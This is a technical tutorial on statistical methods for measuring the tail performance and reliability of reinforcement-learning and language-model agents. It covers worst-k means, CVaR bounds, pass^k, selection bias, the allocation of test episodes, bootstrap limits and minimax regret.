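By the rule of three, an agent with no failures in *n* episodes has an upper 95% confidence bound of about 3/n on its failure probability. For 100 episodes, the exact bound is 2.95%. Two agents with no failures in 100 episodes could therefore have very different failure rates, such as 0.01% and 2%. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7%, so B's record of one failure in 100 episodes is compatible with a true failure rate several times higher than 1%.

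Testers can also use the rule to plan how many episodes to run. To show with 95% confidence that an agent fails less than once in 10,000 episodes, a tester needs about 30,000 episodes without a failure. Importance sampling, which draws dangerous variants more often and then corrects for the oversampling, can reduce this number. The bound applies only to the test distribution. The tester must also define failure before seeing the returns, because a threshold set just below the lowest observed return will always give zero failures.

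### A fixed number or a fixed fraction

In the table, the mean of the 10 lowest returns falls from 700 to 435 as the number of test episodes grows, because ten episodes become a smaller share of the total. Its expected value, like that of the minimum, depends on the number of episodes. The mean of the lowest tenth of returns instead estimates a fixed quantity, CVaR at level 0.1, which is 524.5 for this agent.

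This matters when researchers compare tail scores from different tests. Suppose one team averages the worst 2 of 20 episodes and another the worst 10 of 500. Both might describe the result as performance in the worst episodes, but the first result covers the worst 10% and the second the worst 2%. For the agent in the table, the first team would get 536 on average and the second 460, a 76-point gap due entirely to the choice of *k* and *n*.

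The two results also differ in precision, with a standard error of about 40 points for the worst 2 of 20 and 16 points for the worst 10 of 500. If the second team has saved all 500 returns, it can average the worst 50 to estimate the worst tenth, which is comparable with the first team's result and much more precise. The first team cannot estimate the worst 2%, because 2% of 20 episodes is less than half an episode.

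### How precise is the worst-k mean?

For a fixed fraction α = k/n and a large *n*, the variance of the worst-k mean is approximately

$$\mathrm{Var}(W_k) \approx \frac{1}{\alpha n}\Big(\mathrm{Var}(R \mid R \le q_\alpha) + (1-\alpha)\,(q_\alpha - \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha)^2\Big).$$

The αn in the denominator is *k*, the number of returns in the average. The first term in the brackets measures the spread of returns within the tail. The second term arises because the number of returns that fall in the true tail varies between samples. At α = 1 the second term disappears and the formula becomes σ²/n, the variance of the mean.

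For normally distributed returns and α = 0.1, the standard error of the average of the worst tenth is 1.93σ/√n, almost twice that of the overall mean. Estimating both equally precisely therefore takes about 3.7 times as many episodes for the worst tenth as for the mean.

The ratio of the worst-10 mean's standard error to the overall mean's is larger when an agent's variation is concentrated in its tail. For B, with 100 episodes, the standard error is 9.5 on the worst-10 mean and 0.95 on the overall mean. B scores 95 points less on a failed episode, so each extra failure lowers the overall mean by 0.95 and the worst-10 mean by 9.5. The worst-10 mean therefore multiplies both the effect of B's failures and the noise in their number by ten.

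The formula assumes that the percentile $q_\alpha$ is unambiguous. It therefore does not apply to A.

### Why the worst-k mean is slightly optimistic

The worst-k mean is, on average, a little higher than the CVaR it estimates. The simplest case is an agent whose returns are uniform between 0 and 1. The expected value of the *i*-th lowest of *n* such returns is i/(n + 1), so the expected average of the *k* lowest is

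$$\mathbb{E}(W_k) = \frac{k+1}{2(n+1)}, \qquad\text{while}\qquad \mathrm{CVaR}_{k/n} = \frac{k}{2n}.$$

With k = 10 and n = 100, the estimate averages 0.0545 and the true value is 0.05.

To see why the error goes in this direction, imagine a tester who already knows the true tenth percentile *q*. This tester could add up how far each return falls short of *q*, counting zero for returns above it, then divide by *k* and subtract the result from *q*. This estimate is correct on average. The ordinary worst-k mean can differ from it in two ways:

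- If fewer than *k* returns fall below *q*, the ordinary method fills the remaining places with returns above *q*, where the informed tester would count them as exactly *q*.
- If more than *k* returns fall below *q*, the ordinary method leaves out the extra ones, so it misses part of the total shortfall.

Both differences make the worst-k mean higher than the informed tester's estimate, and neither can make it lower.

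When returns vary smoothly, the error is usually too small to matter. If f(q) is the density of returns at the percentile, meaning how tightly they cluster there, the excess is approximately

$$\mathbb{E}(W_k) - \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha \approx \frac{1-\alpha}{2\,n\,f(q_\alpha)} .$$

For the agent in the table, this gives 2.6 points after 100 episodes, compared with a standard error of 19. The first figure shrinks in proportion to 1/n, faster than the standard error does.

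The error can be much larger when there is a gap in the returns at the percentile. Each of Agent A's episodes has exactly a 10% chance of being bad, so its CVaR at level 0.1 is 50. But 45% of 100-episode tests will have fewer than ten bad episodes, and the mean of the worst ten will then include at least one return of 100. Averaged over all 100-episode tests, the worst-10 mean is 55.9. With 1,000 episodes, the mean of the lowest 100 averages about 51.9, which is still too high.

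Despite this error, 100 episodes are usually enough to rank A and B correctly on the tail. B's worst-10 mean averages 85.5, about 30 points more than A's, and the standard error of the difference is about 13. That gap is more than two standard errors, while the gap in the overall means is only about half of one. Measuring the tail to a given precision takes more episodes, but two agents may also differ far more there.

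### A lower bound on CVaR

A standard error describes the typical size of an error, and it relies on *n* being large. Someone who needs assurance about an agent may prefer a lower confidence bound, a number that is below the true CVaR with a stated probability at any sample size. Thomas and Learned-Miller published such a bound in 2019 as a weighted sum of the sorted values. *Bounding Conditional Value-at-Risk via Auxiliary Distributions with Bounded Discrepancies* (2025) gives an equivalent bound in a simpler form, stated in terms of CVaR itself. (In a separate list of corrections, Thomas (2020), in *Concentration Inequalities for Conditional Value at Risk Errata*, fixes an equation in the 2019 paper that confuses the upper and lower tails.)

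The bound uses the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which limits how far a sample can misrepresent the distribution it came from. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true share of returns at or below *x* exceeds the observed share by no more than

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

for every *x* at once. The tester then assumes the worst distribution that this allows. Let *a* be the lowest possible return. The tester removes a share ε of the probability from the top of the sample and places it at *a*. The worst fraction α of the altered distribution consists of a share ε at *a*, followed by the worst α − ε of the real sample. Its average is the lower bound:

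$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha \;\ge\; \frac{\varepsilon}{\alpha}\,a + \Big(1-\frac{\varepsilon}{\alpha}\Big)\,\widehat{\mathrm{CVaR}}_{\alpha-\varepsilon} .$$

If ε is at least as large as α, the bound equals *a*, the lowest possible return. This happens in a test of ordinary size: with 100 episodes and δ = 0.05, ε is 0.122, so the bound provides no information about the worst tenth of returns. The bound rises above *a* only with 150 or more episodes. If agent A's returns cannot be negative and the lowest 10% of its test returns are all 50, the bound is 31 after 1,000 episodes and 44 after 10,000, while the true value is 50.

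The bound is this cautious because it holds for every distribution with the same lowest return, including those with rare, very low returns that the sample missed. The gap between the bound and the estimate shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/(α√n), so it takes many episodes to narrow the gap when α is small. According to *PAC-Bayesian Bound for the Conditional Value at Risk* (2020), Brown (2007) and Wang and Gao (2010) showed that for bounded variables the error can shrink in proportion to 1/√(αn) instead. At α = 0.01, this makes the error ten times smaller, ignoring constants.

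When returns have no lower limit, *a* has no finite value, and a single unseen episode could make the CVaR arbitrarily low. A bound then requires an assumption about how quickly extreme returns become rare. *Concentration bounds for empirical conditional value-at-risk* (2018) derives bounds for this case.

### Success on every attempt

When each episode either succeeds or fails, the minimum over *k* episodes is 1 if all of them succeed and 0 otherwise. If the agent succeeds with probability *p* in a given variant, the expected minimum over *k* episodes is $p^k$. For example, with a success rate of 0.9 and *k* = 8, the expected minimum is about 0.43.

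Researchers use this statistic for agents built on large language models that use software tools to complete tasks, such as changing a customer's order. Each task is an environment variant, and further attempts at it are repeats. The statistic, which Yao and colleagues introduced in 2024, is called pass^k. It is the probability that *k* attempts at the same task all succeed, averaged over tasks:

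$$\mathrm{pass}^k = \mathbb{E}(p^k).$$

The similarly named pass@k is the probability that at least one of the *k* attempts succeeds.

Pass^k raises each task's success rate to the *k*-th power before averaging over tasks, so it depends on how an agent's failures are distributed over tasks. Suppose one agent succeeds 90% of the time on every task, while another always succeeds on 90% of tasks and never on the rest. Both have an overall success rate of 90%, but at k = 8 the first scores 43% and the second 90%. CVaR over pooled episodes would be the same for both.

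To estimate pass^k, a tester runs each task *n* times, with *n* at least *k*, and counts the successes, *c*. As *WRIT* (2026) sets out, the estimate for one task is the fraction of all possible groups of *k* attempts that contain only successes:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{pass}^k} = \binom{c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

The estimate is correct on average but very noisy for a single task. *AgentWorld* (2026) gives an example in which an agent succeeds in 8 of 10 trials, so the formula gives 1/45, or 2.2%, for *k* = 8. *AgentWorld* takes this as the chance that eight users in a row have a good experience. But if the agent's true success rate is 80%, that chance is 0.8^8, or 17%. With ten trials, the estimate can only be 0, 2.2%, 20% or 100%, and it averages 17% over many repeated tests of such an agent. The formula is therefore more useful when its results are averaged over many tasks, or when there are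 many more trials than *k*.

Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, ran language-model agents 20 times on each of 507 business tasks, such as processing refunds and updating insurance claims. Claude Opus 5 had the highest single-attempt success rate, 66.5%, and succeeded on all 20 attempts for 47.5% of tasks. GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 had single-attempt success rates of 58.3% and 57.4%, a difference well within the margin of error, but GPT-6 Astra succeeded all 20 times on 46.9% of tasks and Kimi-K3 on only 17.6%. On the tasks each did not always solve, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in about 22% of attempts and Kimi-K3 in about 48%. GPT-6 Astra's failures are concentrated on particular tasks, which a user could learn not to give it, while Kimi-K3's are spread over most of the test.

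*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) divides tasks into those that an agent always, sometimes or never solves. In Li and colleagues' results, the small model Qwen3.8-27B always solved 11% of tasks, never solved another 11%, and sometimes solved the remaining 78%. These shares also depend on the number of attempts, since an agent with a true success rate of 95% on a task has a 36% chance of solving it 20 times in a row.

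Because pass^k falls as *k* rises, results with different *k* are not comparable. In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026), the best result over 17 programming tasks is 78.8%, also for Claude Opus 5 but at *k* = 3. The gap between pass@k and pass^k at the same *k* is easier to interpret. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-stage data analysis, GPT-6 Astra's pass@3 and pass^3 are equal on one group of tasks, so on each of those tasks it must have succeeded in all three attempts or in none.

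*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) extends the requirement from repeats to similar variants. Its test has 544 simple questions, such as counting the mugs without steam in a picture, arranged in families of four. The five best of 18 models answer 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. When a model must answer consistently across repeated attempts and all the questions in a family, their average falls to 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. Each of the five gets at least one correct answer in every family. The results do not show how often these models fail on simple questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues built each family from a question that at least one model had already got wrong.

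The number of checks within an episode has a similar effect to the number of episodes. *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) tests language-model agents on everyday tasks and counts an attempt as a success only if it meets every criterion for that task. One task is to choose a restaurant for a dinner party and name the files that support the choice. Of 531 attempts, 522 picked the right restaurant, but only 152 met all nine criteria. Another 331 failed only because they did not name the required files, and scored the same as an attempt that recommended a closed restaurant would have. A low all-success rate can therefore reflect strict grading as much as unreliable behaviour.

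## How should test runs be divided among variants, repeats and training seeds?

A tester with 1,000 episodes to run could test one agent once in each of 1,000 variants, test it ten times in each of 100 variants, or test five separately trained agents once in each of 200 variants. Using the episodes on new variants is usually best for estimating an agent's overall mean or the mean of its worst episodes. Repeats help identify the variants where the agent usually does badly, and extra training seeds help measure how reliably the training method produces good agents.

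### Worst episodes and worst variants

A low return can come from a hard variant, bad luck within the episode, or both. The previous section described an agent whose returns are roughly normal, with a mean of 700 and a standard deviation of 100. Suppose its average return has a standard deviation of 80 across variants, and its returns on repeats of the same variant have a standard deviation of 60. The two variances add up to the overall variance, since 80² + 60² = 100².

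The worst tenth of a normal distribution averages 1.755 standard deviations below the mean. The agent's worst tenth of episodes therefore averages 700 − 1.755 × 100 = 524.5, while its worst tenth of variants averages 700 − 1.755 × 80 = 559.6. The variant average is higher because luck averages out over many repeats of each variant. The worst episodes average 175.5 points below the mean, with about 112 of those points due to hard variants and about 63 due to bad luck. Rerunning the agent in the variants that produced those episodes would raise the average to about 588.

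Whether to look at the worst episodes or the worst variants depends on how the agent will be used. The worst episodes matter to the owner of a delivery robot that covers new ground on every trip, because the robot will experience the full variation between episodes. A robot that will spend years in one warehouse faces the same variant every day, so chance differences between episodes will average out, and its buyer should look at the worst variants.

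### Why the worst variants look worse than they are

To rank variants, a tester must estimate the agent's average return in each one from a limited number of repeats. Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of success in every variant, and the tester runs it ten times in each of many variants. By chance, it will succeed all ten times in about 35% of variants, nine times in 39%, eight times in 19% and seven times or fewer in 7%. The worst tenth by observed score consists of that last group plus some of the variants with eight successes. The average observed success rate in this worst tenth is 71.5%.

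No variant in this example is harder than any other, so fresh runs in the lowest-scoring tenth would succeed about 90% of the time. The tester might still conclude that those variants give the agent trouble, because ranking by a noisy score picks out the variants with the unluckiest runs. Statisticians call this error selection bias. More repeats reduce it slowly. With 100 repeats per variant, the lowest-scoring tenth would still appear to succeed only about 84% of the time.

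The same problem occurs in reverse when researchers pick the best of several options. *Estimating the Maximum Expected Value* (van Hasselt, 2013) proves that the highest sample average overestimates the highest true average, unless the highest sample average always belongs to one of the truly best options. With the signs reversed, the lowest observed average underestimates the lowest true one. The same holds for the worst *k* variants, because the observed average of the truly worst *k* is correct on average, and the tester picks the *k* with the lowest observed scores, whose average can be no higher.

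Selection bias also affects the choice between agents. *Let's Play Again* (Clary, Foley and colleagues, 2019) points out that researchers often train several agents from different seeds and report the best-scoring one. This favours agents whose scores vary a lot, and the bias grows with the number of agents and shrinks with the number of test episodes.

### Scoring the worst variants on fresh runs

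The usual correction is to select on one set of runs and score on another. Clary and colleagues list this as one remedy when choosing the best agent, and *No Regrets* applies it to an agent's worst levels. It requires few extra episodes when the tail is small. If a tester has run every variant ten times, running each variant in the worst tenth ten more times adds only 10% to the number of episodes.

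Fresh runs correctly estimate the agent's performance in the selected variants, but these may not be the worst ones. Suppose the agent's true success rate is 60% in a tenth of the variants and 90% in the rest. After ten repeats in each, about 30% of the variants in the observed worst tenth are ones with a 90% success rate where the agent was unlucky. The selected variants average 56.5% in the original runs and 69% in fresh runs. The true figure for the worst tenth is 60%, so in this case using fresh runs increases the error from 3.5 to 9 percentage points.

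The fresh score tends to be too high because no set of *k* variants can have a lower true average than the truly worst *k*. It is correct on average only if the selection never includes a wrong variant, as when all variants are equally hard. Van Hasselt proves the corresponding result for the best of several options and shows that the error from scoring on fresh data can be larger than the error from selecting and scoring on the same data. In one of his examples, from earlier work by Varma and Simon, a classifier has a true error rate of 50%. Taking the lowest error among several settings gives an estimate of 41.7%, and selecting and scoring on separate data gives 54.2%. He also notes that, for most families of distributions of interest, the best true average has no unbiased estimator.

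The table shows both errors for the agent with a mean of 700, assuming a large number of variants. The agent's true average over its worst tenth of variants is 559.6.

| Repeats per variant for ranking | Score on the same runs | Score on fresh runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 524.5 | 587.7 |
| 5 | 551.9 | 566.9 |
| 10 | 555.7 | 563.4 |

On average, the two scores lie on either side of the true value, so publishing both gives a rough idea of the error. In this table, the true value is also close to their midpoint, which happens when the variants' true averages are spread smoothly and the noise is small in comparison. When all variants have a success rate of 90%, however, the two scores are 71.5% and 90%, and their midpoint of about 81% is too low.

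If two agents have the same true average score in each variant but one agent's scores vary more from run to run, that agent will look worse in its worst variants when it is scored on the same runs used to pick them, and better when it is scored on fresh runs.

A tester who cannot do more runs can split the existing ones. *Addressing Maximization Bias in Reinforcement Learning with Two-Sample Testing* (2022) describes a version that selects on one half of the data and scores on the other, then swaps the halves and averages the two results to reduce noise. With ten repeats, each ranking uses only five, so the result for the agent in the table would average 566.9 instead of 563.4. Ranking on nine repeats and scoring on the tenth, in rotation, selects better, but each score depends on a single run.

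### Dividing a fixed number of episodes

Suppose a tester runs *m* variants with *r* repeats each. If $\sigma_V^2$ is the variance of the true averages between variants and $\sigma_E^2$ the variance between repeats, the variance of the overall mean is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar{R}) = \frac{\sigma_V^2}{m} + \frac{\sigma_E^2}{mr}.$$

When the total number of episodes *mr* is fixed, only the first term depends on how they are divided, and it is smallest with one run per variant. For the example agent, the standard error is 3.2 points with 1,000 variants run once each and 8.2 points with 100 variants run ten times each. One run per variant is also best for estimating the mean of the worst episodes, because each return is then an independent draw from the test distribution.

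Ning, Li and Kong (2026), in *Agentic RAG Evaluation*, tested this principle on language models that search the web to answer questions. They compared two search strategies and measured the standard error of the difference in answer quality. Each of three test designs used about 34 million tokens of model text:

| Questions | Searches per question | Answers per search | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
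| 446 | 2 | 1 | 1.03 |
| 298 | 3 | 1 | 1.18 |
| 174 | 2 | 5 | 1.54 |

In this table, a "search" is one complete attempt to gather evidence, with several queries. The design with the most questions was the most precise, but it needed 5,435 search requests, compared with 2,128 for the design with repeated answers. Ning and colleagues could not establish which of the two gives more precision per dollar. Similarly, adding variants may not give the most precision per dollar when each one is expensive, for instance when someone has to build each terrain for a physical robot.

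Estimating the mean of the worst variants does require repeats, and the problem has a close parallel in finance. A bank simulates many market scenarios and, within each one, runs further simulations to estimate its loss. Scenarios correspond to variants and the inner simulations to repeats. Gordy and Juneja (2008), in *Nested Simulation in Portfolio Risk Measurement*, work out the error that noisy inner simulations cause in a tail average. Translated to returns, the observed mean of the worst fraction α of variants is too low by approximately

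$$\frac{f(q_\alpha)\,s^2}{2\,\alpha\,r},$$

where $q_\alpha$ is the cutoff for the worst variants, $f(q_\alpha)$ is the density of the variants' true averages there, and $s^2$ is the variance between repeats in variants near the cutoff. Doubling the repeats halves this error, but it also halves the number of variants, which makes the estimate noisier. With a total of *N* episodes, the mean squared error is approximately

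$$\frac{V r}{N} + \frac{b^2}{r^2},$$

where *V* and *b* are constants that depend on the agent and the test distribution. It is smallest when *r* grows in proportion to $N^{1/3}$ and *m* in proportion to $N^{2/3}$. A tester with eight times the budget should therefore double the repeats and quadruple the variants.

For the example agent and 1,000 episodes, the typical error is about 36 points with one run in each of 1,000 variants, 14 points with five runs in each of 200, and 25 points with 25 runs in each of 40. The best split is close to five runs per variant. With 8,000 episodes, it is about ten runs in each of 800 variants.

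*Improved Convergence Rate of Nested Simulation with LSE on Sieve* (2023) notes that this rule needs no assumption about how the average outcome depends on the scenario. The paper studies an alternative that fits a function to the results from all scenarios. For a parameter such as friction, runs at one value would then help estimate the average outcome at nearby values, which would reduce the need for repeats. Fitting such a function would be harder for mazes, where moving one wall can block the only route.

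A tester can also decide during the test where to add repeats. *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation* (2026) does this for language-model agents on 70 airline customer-service scenarios, using 824 recorded trials. Its method favours scenarios where failures seem likely or would be serious, and updates its estimates after every trial. It used 2.8% of its trials on scenarios that never fail, compared with 34% when trials were spread uniformly. This advantage shrank as the trial budget approached the total number of recorded trials. Because such a test oversamples failures, its raw failure rate overstates the agent's overall rate.

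### Pooling agents from different training seeds

All these calculations concern a single trained agent. Suppose instead that five training seeds produce four agents that return 100 in every episode and one that returns 0 in every episode, and that the tester runs each agent 100 times. There are at least two ways to calculate a tail score:

- The tester can calculate each agent's worst-10 mean and average the results, which gives (4 × 100 + 0)/5 = 80.
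- The tester can pool all 500 episodes and average the worst 50, which all come from the failed agent, so the result is 0.

The figure of 80 estimates how well an agent from a new training run will do, on average, in its own worst tenth of episodes. The figure of 0 describes the worst tenth of outcomes when both the agent and the episode are random, as for a customer who receives one robot from a fleet of separately trained robots. A developer who can test all five agents and discard the failure gets a worst-10 mean of 100 instead.

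If each agent has the same number of episodes, the pooled score cannot exceed the average of the separate scores. Pooling takes the lowest tenth of all returns, whichever agents they come from, while separate scoring takes the lowest tenth from every agent. *No Regrets* calculates the tail separately for each seed and then averages, so its curves estimate the tail performance of a newly trained agent.

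Averaging over agents before looking for the worst variants can hide failures completely. Suppose ten agents each return 0 in a different tenth of the variants and 100 in the others. Every agent has a worst-tenth mean of 0, but the average over agents is 90 in every variant, so no variant looks harder than the others.

Clary and colleagues found that the split between variation across trained agents and variation across runs of the same agent differs from game to game. They trained ten agents per algorithm on each of five Atari games and ran each agent 100 times. On Space Invaders, the scores formed two clusters only when the researchers pooled all the agents. On Q*bert, the scores of individual agents trained with one algorithm formed two clusters, and the mean of 2,425 was among their least frequent scores. Plotting each agent's scores separately distinguishes these cases.

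### Risk across training runs and across episodes

Chan and colleagues measure the two kinds of risk separately, with one CVaR across training runs and another across episodes of a fixed policy. In the example with five agents, the worst fifth of training runs scores 0, but each agent gets the same return in every episode, so the risk comes entirely from training.

One study trained five algorithms 30 times on each of several simulated robot tasks and ran every final policy 30 times. SAC and TD3 had the best median performance and were about equal on it, but both ranked relatively poorly on reliability after training, measured by the spread and the CVaR of a fixed policy's returns. SAC was more reliable than TD3 on every measure taken during training. On 60 Atari games, Rainbow had better median performance than IQN, but IQN did better on many of the reliability measures.

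Chan and colleagues divide each measure by the algorithm's typical performance, so these rankings do not directly show which algorithm has the higher tail return. For measures taken after training, they divide by the median. An algorithm with a median return of 1,000 and a CVaR of 500 would get 0.5, and one with a median of 400 and a CVaR of 300 would get 0.75. The second would rank as more reliable, although its worst episodes have lower returns.

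Readers can also misread a percentile plot if they don't know what was ranked. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) introduces a method in which an adversary pushes a simulated robot while it learns to move, and motivates the method with CVaR across possible versions of the environment's physics. However, its percentile plots rank 50 policies per task that differ in their training seed. The tenth percentile therefore shows the result of an unlucky training run, not of an ordinary policy in difficult conditions. Separate graphs show how average return changes with the robot's mass and with friction.

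Pinto and colleagues report large gains from their method over ordinary training for three robots, Half-Cheetah, Swimmer and Hopper. But when they compare only the best policy from each method, ordinary training is slightly ahead for Hopper (3,614 against 3,590) and Swimmer (358 against 354). Without disturbances, a developer who can train 50 policies and keep the best would gain nothing from their method on these two tasks. A developer who can train only one would probably benefit, since the method's average over all 50 policies was higher.

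### How many training seeds are enough?

Extra test episodes cannot make up for too few training seeds. In the example with five agents, treating all 500 episodes as independent gives a standard error of about 1.8 on the overall mean of 80. Treating each agent as one observation gives 20, which is the right figure for predicting how the training method will perform in future. For the same reason, Chan and colleagues resample whole training runs to calculate confidence intervals. A tester with several repeats per variant should likewise keep all the repeats of a variant together when resampling.

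The number of seeds needed to detect a difference Δ between two methods, with 80% power at the usual 5% significance level, is approximately

$$n \approx \frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2} \approx \frac{15.7\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

per method, where σ is the standard deviation between seeds. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, reports a σ of about 5 percentage points in its own experiments. A gain of 5 points then takes 16 seeds per method to establish, and a gain of 2 points takes 99.

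Comparing methods on tail scores can take many more training seeds than comparing them on means. In the block-sorting task, Rigter and colleagues found standard deviations of 0.09 and 0.12 on the worst-10 mean. Detecting a difference of 0.05 with that much variation would take about 71 seeds per method. Their five seeds were enough only because the difference they found was about six times as large.

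A few training seeds can also give similar results by chance. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, trained every method with 20 seeds on eight tasks. The half-width of the 95% confidence interval fell from about 90% of the mean with two seeds to 22% with five, and changed little after that. On the hardest tasks, it was still about 30% with 20 seeds because training occasionally failed. On two tasks, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20 because the first few runs happened to give similar results. If one training run in five fails, a test with five seeds has a 33% chance of including no failures.

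Most confidence intervals in this field come from the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the observed scores. Jordan, White and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, checked how often these intervals contain the true value. They ran eight algorithms about 334,000 times on each of 14 simple tasks, treated those results as the truth, and drew smaller samples from them. For an average score that weights all tasks equally, the 95% intervals were reliable only with about 100 seeds per algorithm and task, while many influential papers use one to five.

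### Why the bootstrap fails for a minimum

To apply the bootstrap to one agent's test, a tester draws *n* returns at random from the *n* observed returns, with replacement, and calculates the statistic for this sample. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the results serves as a confidence interval. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends the method because returns are often skewed. Its example code calculates an interval for any single-number metric, including the minimum, for which the method does not work.

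A resample contains only observed returns, so its minimum can never be below the observed one. The population minimum, by contrast, is usually lower. If a single episode has the lowest return, the chance that a resample includes it is

$$1-\Big(1-\frac{1}{n}\Big)^n \;\to\; 1-\frac{1}{e} \approx 63\% .$$

About 63% of bootstrap resamples reproduce the observed minimum exactly, and a larger test does not change this. *CLT and Edgeworth Expansion for m-out-of-n Bootstrap Estimators of The Studentized Median* (2025) includes a proof for the equivalent case of a maximum. For agent B, with one return of 0 and 99 returns of 95, the bootstrapped minimum is 0 in 63% of resamples and 95 in the rest. If B's test had contained no failures, every resample would have a minimum of 95, and the bootstrap interval would have zero width.

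Success rates of 100% cause the same problem, because the bootstrap then gives an interval from 100% to 100%. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) uses the bootstrap for mean returns over 50 training seeds, but a Wilson interval for the probability that a new seed will succeed. When all *n* seeds succeed, the lower end of a 95% Wilson interval is n/(n + 1.96²), which is 92.9% for 50 seeds.

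One way to fix the bootstrap for the minimum is to draw smaller resamples, a method called the *m*-out-of-*n* bootstrap. With 10 draws from 100 returns, only about 10% of resamples include the lowest return, so the resampled minimums no longer pile up on one value. *Bootstrap Methods in Econometrics* (2018) credits Swanepoel (1986) with the conditions under which this works for a maximum, and the software package *moonboot* (2024) implements several versions. The tester must still convert the result from samples of size *m* to size *n*, which requires knowing or estimating how quickly the minimum falls as the sample grows. That rate depends on the lower tail of the returns, where the test has little data.

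It is often easier to use a low percentile instead of the minimum, because its confidence interval requires no assumption about the shape of the tail. In 100 independent episodes, the number of returns below the true tenth percentile follows a binomial distribution with a mean of 10 and is between 5 and 16 about 96% of the time. The range from the fifth-lowest to the seventeenth-lowest return is therefore an approximately 96% confidence interval for that percentile.

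The ordinary bootstrap also works for the worst-k mean if *k* is a fixed fraction of a large sample and returns vary continuously around the cutoff. When *k* is only two or three, it behaves much as it does for the minimum. Whatever *k* is, the bootstrap cannot account for a kind of failure that never occurred in the test, so a tester who needs a guarantee should use either the rule of three or the previous section's lower bound on CVaR.

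## Is a low return the agent's failure or a property of the variant?

Ranking variants by an agent's average return shows where the agent scores low, but not why. The agent may have handled a variant badly, or the variant may allow no better score. For example, if solid walls surround the goal of a maze, no agent can reach it.

One such maze makes the minimum useless for comparing agents, because every agent has the same minimum. Unsolvable variants also limit the worst-k mean. Suppose success scores 1, failure scores 0, and 5 of 100 variants are unsolvable. Even a perfect agent's ten lowest returns are then five 0s and five 1s, so no agent's worst-10 mean can exceed 0.5. More generally, the earlier formula for pass-or-fail episodes gives the limit, with the share of unsolvable variants as the failure rate.

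This limit varies by chance if each agent gets its own random draw of variants. When each variant has a 5% chance of being unsolvable, the number of unsolvable variants in a set of 100 has a standard deviation of about 2.2. Two perfect agents could easily get worst-10 means of 0.3 and 0.7. Testing both agents in the same 100 variants removes this source of error.

The scoring rule can also limit how high an agent can score. *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?* (Gilewicz, Galus and Wojdas, 2026) tests simulated four-legged robots that receive commands to walk and turn. An episode succeeds if the robot never falls and ends far enough from its starting point. A robot that obeys a command to turn may curve back and end too close. Even if it obeyed every command perfectly, Boston Dynamics' Spot would succeed in only about 62% of episodes, compared with 95% for Google's Barkour. On flat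 ground, the trained policies succeeded about 61% of the time for Spot and 92% for Barkour, so nearly all of the difference between the two robots comes from the test.

### Regret and minimax regret

Regret allows for the difficulty of the variant by comparing the agent with the best possible policy there:

$$\mathrm{Regret}(\pi,\theta) = U(\pi^*_\theta,\theta) - U(\pi,\theta).$$

Here U(π, θ) is the expected return of policy π in variant θ, and $\pi^*_\theta$ is the best policy for that variant. In an unsolvable maze, the best policy fails too, so regret is zero.

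Suppose the best possible returns in two variants are 20 and 100, and an agent gets 18 and 40. Evaluating by minimum return would single out the first variant, even though the agent's regret is 2 there and 60 in the second, so almost all the room for improvement is in the second.

Ranking agents by worst-case regret instead of worst-case return can also change which of two agents ranks higher. Suppose 10 of 100 variants are icy, with a best possible return of 20, and the other 90 are dry, with a best possible return of 100. Agent C gets 18 in every icy variant and 100 in every dry one. Agent D gets 20 in every icy variant, 40 in ten of the dry ones, and 100 in the other 80. D ranks higher on worst-case return, with 20 against C's 18, but C ranks higher on worst-case regret, with 2 against D's 60.

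| Statistic | Agent C | Agent D | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall mean return | 91.8 | 86 | C |
| Worst-10 mean return | 18 | 20 | D |
| Overall mean regret | 0.2 | 6 | C |
| Mean of the ten largest regrets | 2 | 60 | C |

D has the higher worst-10 mean because its ten lowest returns all come from ice, so the score leaves out its failures on dry ground. Across all variants, the average best possible return is 92 for both agents, so the agent with the higher mean return must have the lower mean regret. Differences in difficulty between variants can therefore distort a ranking by tail scores, but not a ranking by overall means, as long as the agents face the same variants.

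Minimax regret is a rule for choosing a policy. It selects the one whose largest regret over all variants is smallest:

$$\min_{\pi}\,\max_{\theta}\,\mathrm{Regret}(\pi,\theta).$$

*Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) credits minimax regret to the statistician Leonard Savage, who proposed it in 1951. The paper compares it with maximin, which selects the policy with the highest minimum return. In one example, one policy returns 0 in both of two variants, while another returns 100 in the first variant and −1 in the second. Maximin selects the policy that always returns 0, even though it never achieves anything. Minimax regret selects the other, useful policy because its largest regret is 1, compared with 100 for the policy that always returns 0.

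Another of their examples has five variants, and any return of 75 or more counts as a success. One policy returns 75 in every variant. Each alternative returns 100 in four variants and 0 in the other, for a higher mean of 80. Minimax regret selects the policy that always succeeds, because its largest regret is 25 and each alternative's is 100.

Dennis and colleagues generalize these examples by proving that if some policy succeeds in every solvable variant, minimax regret will select a policy that does so. The proof assumes that the gap between the worst success and the best failure is larger than the spread within either group. Without this condition, the result can fail. Suppose failure scores 0, success scores between 40 and 100, and the best possible returns in two variants are 100 and 40. A policy that gets 40 in both has a largest regret of 60. A policy that gets 100 in the first and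 fails in the second has a largest regret of 40, so minimax regret ranks it above the policy that succeeds in both.

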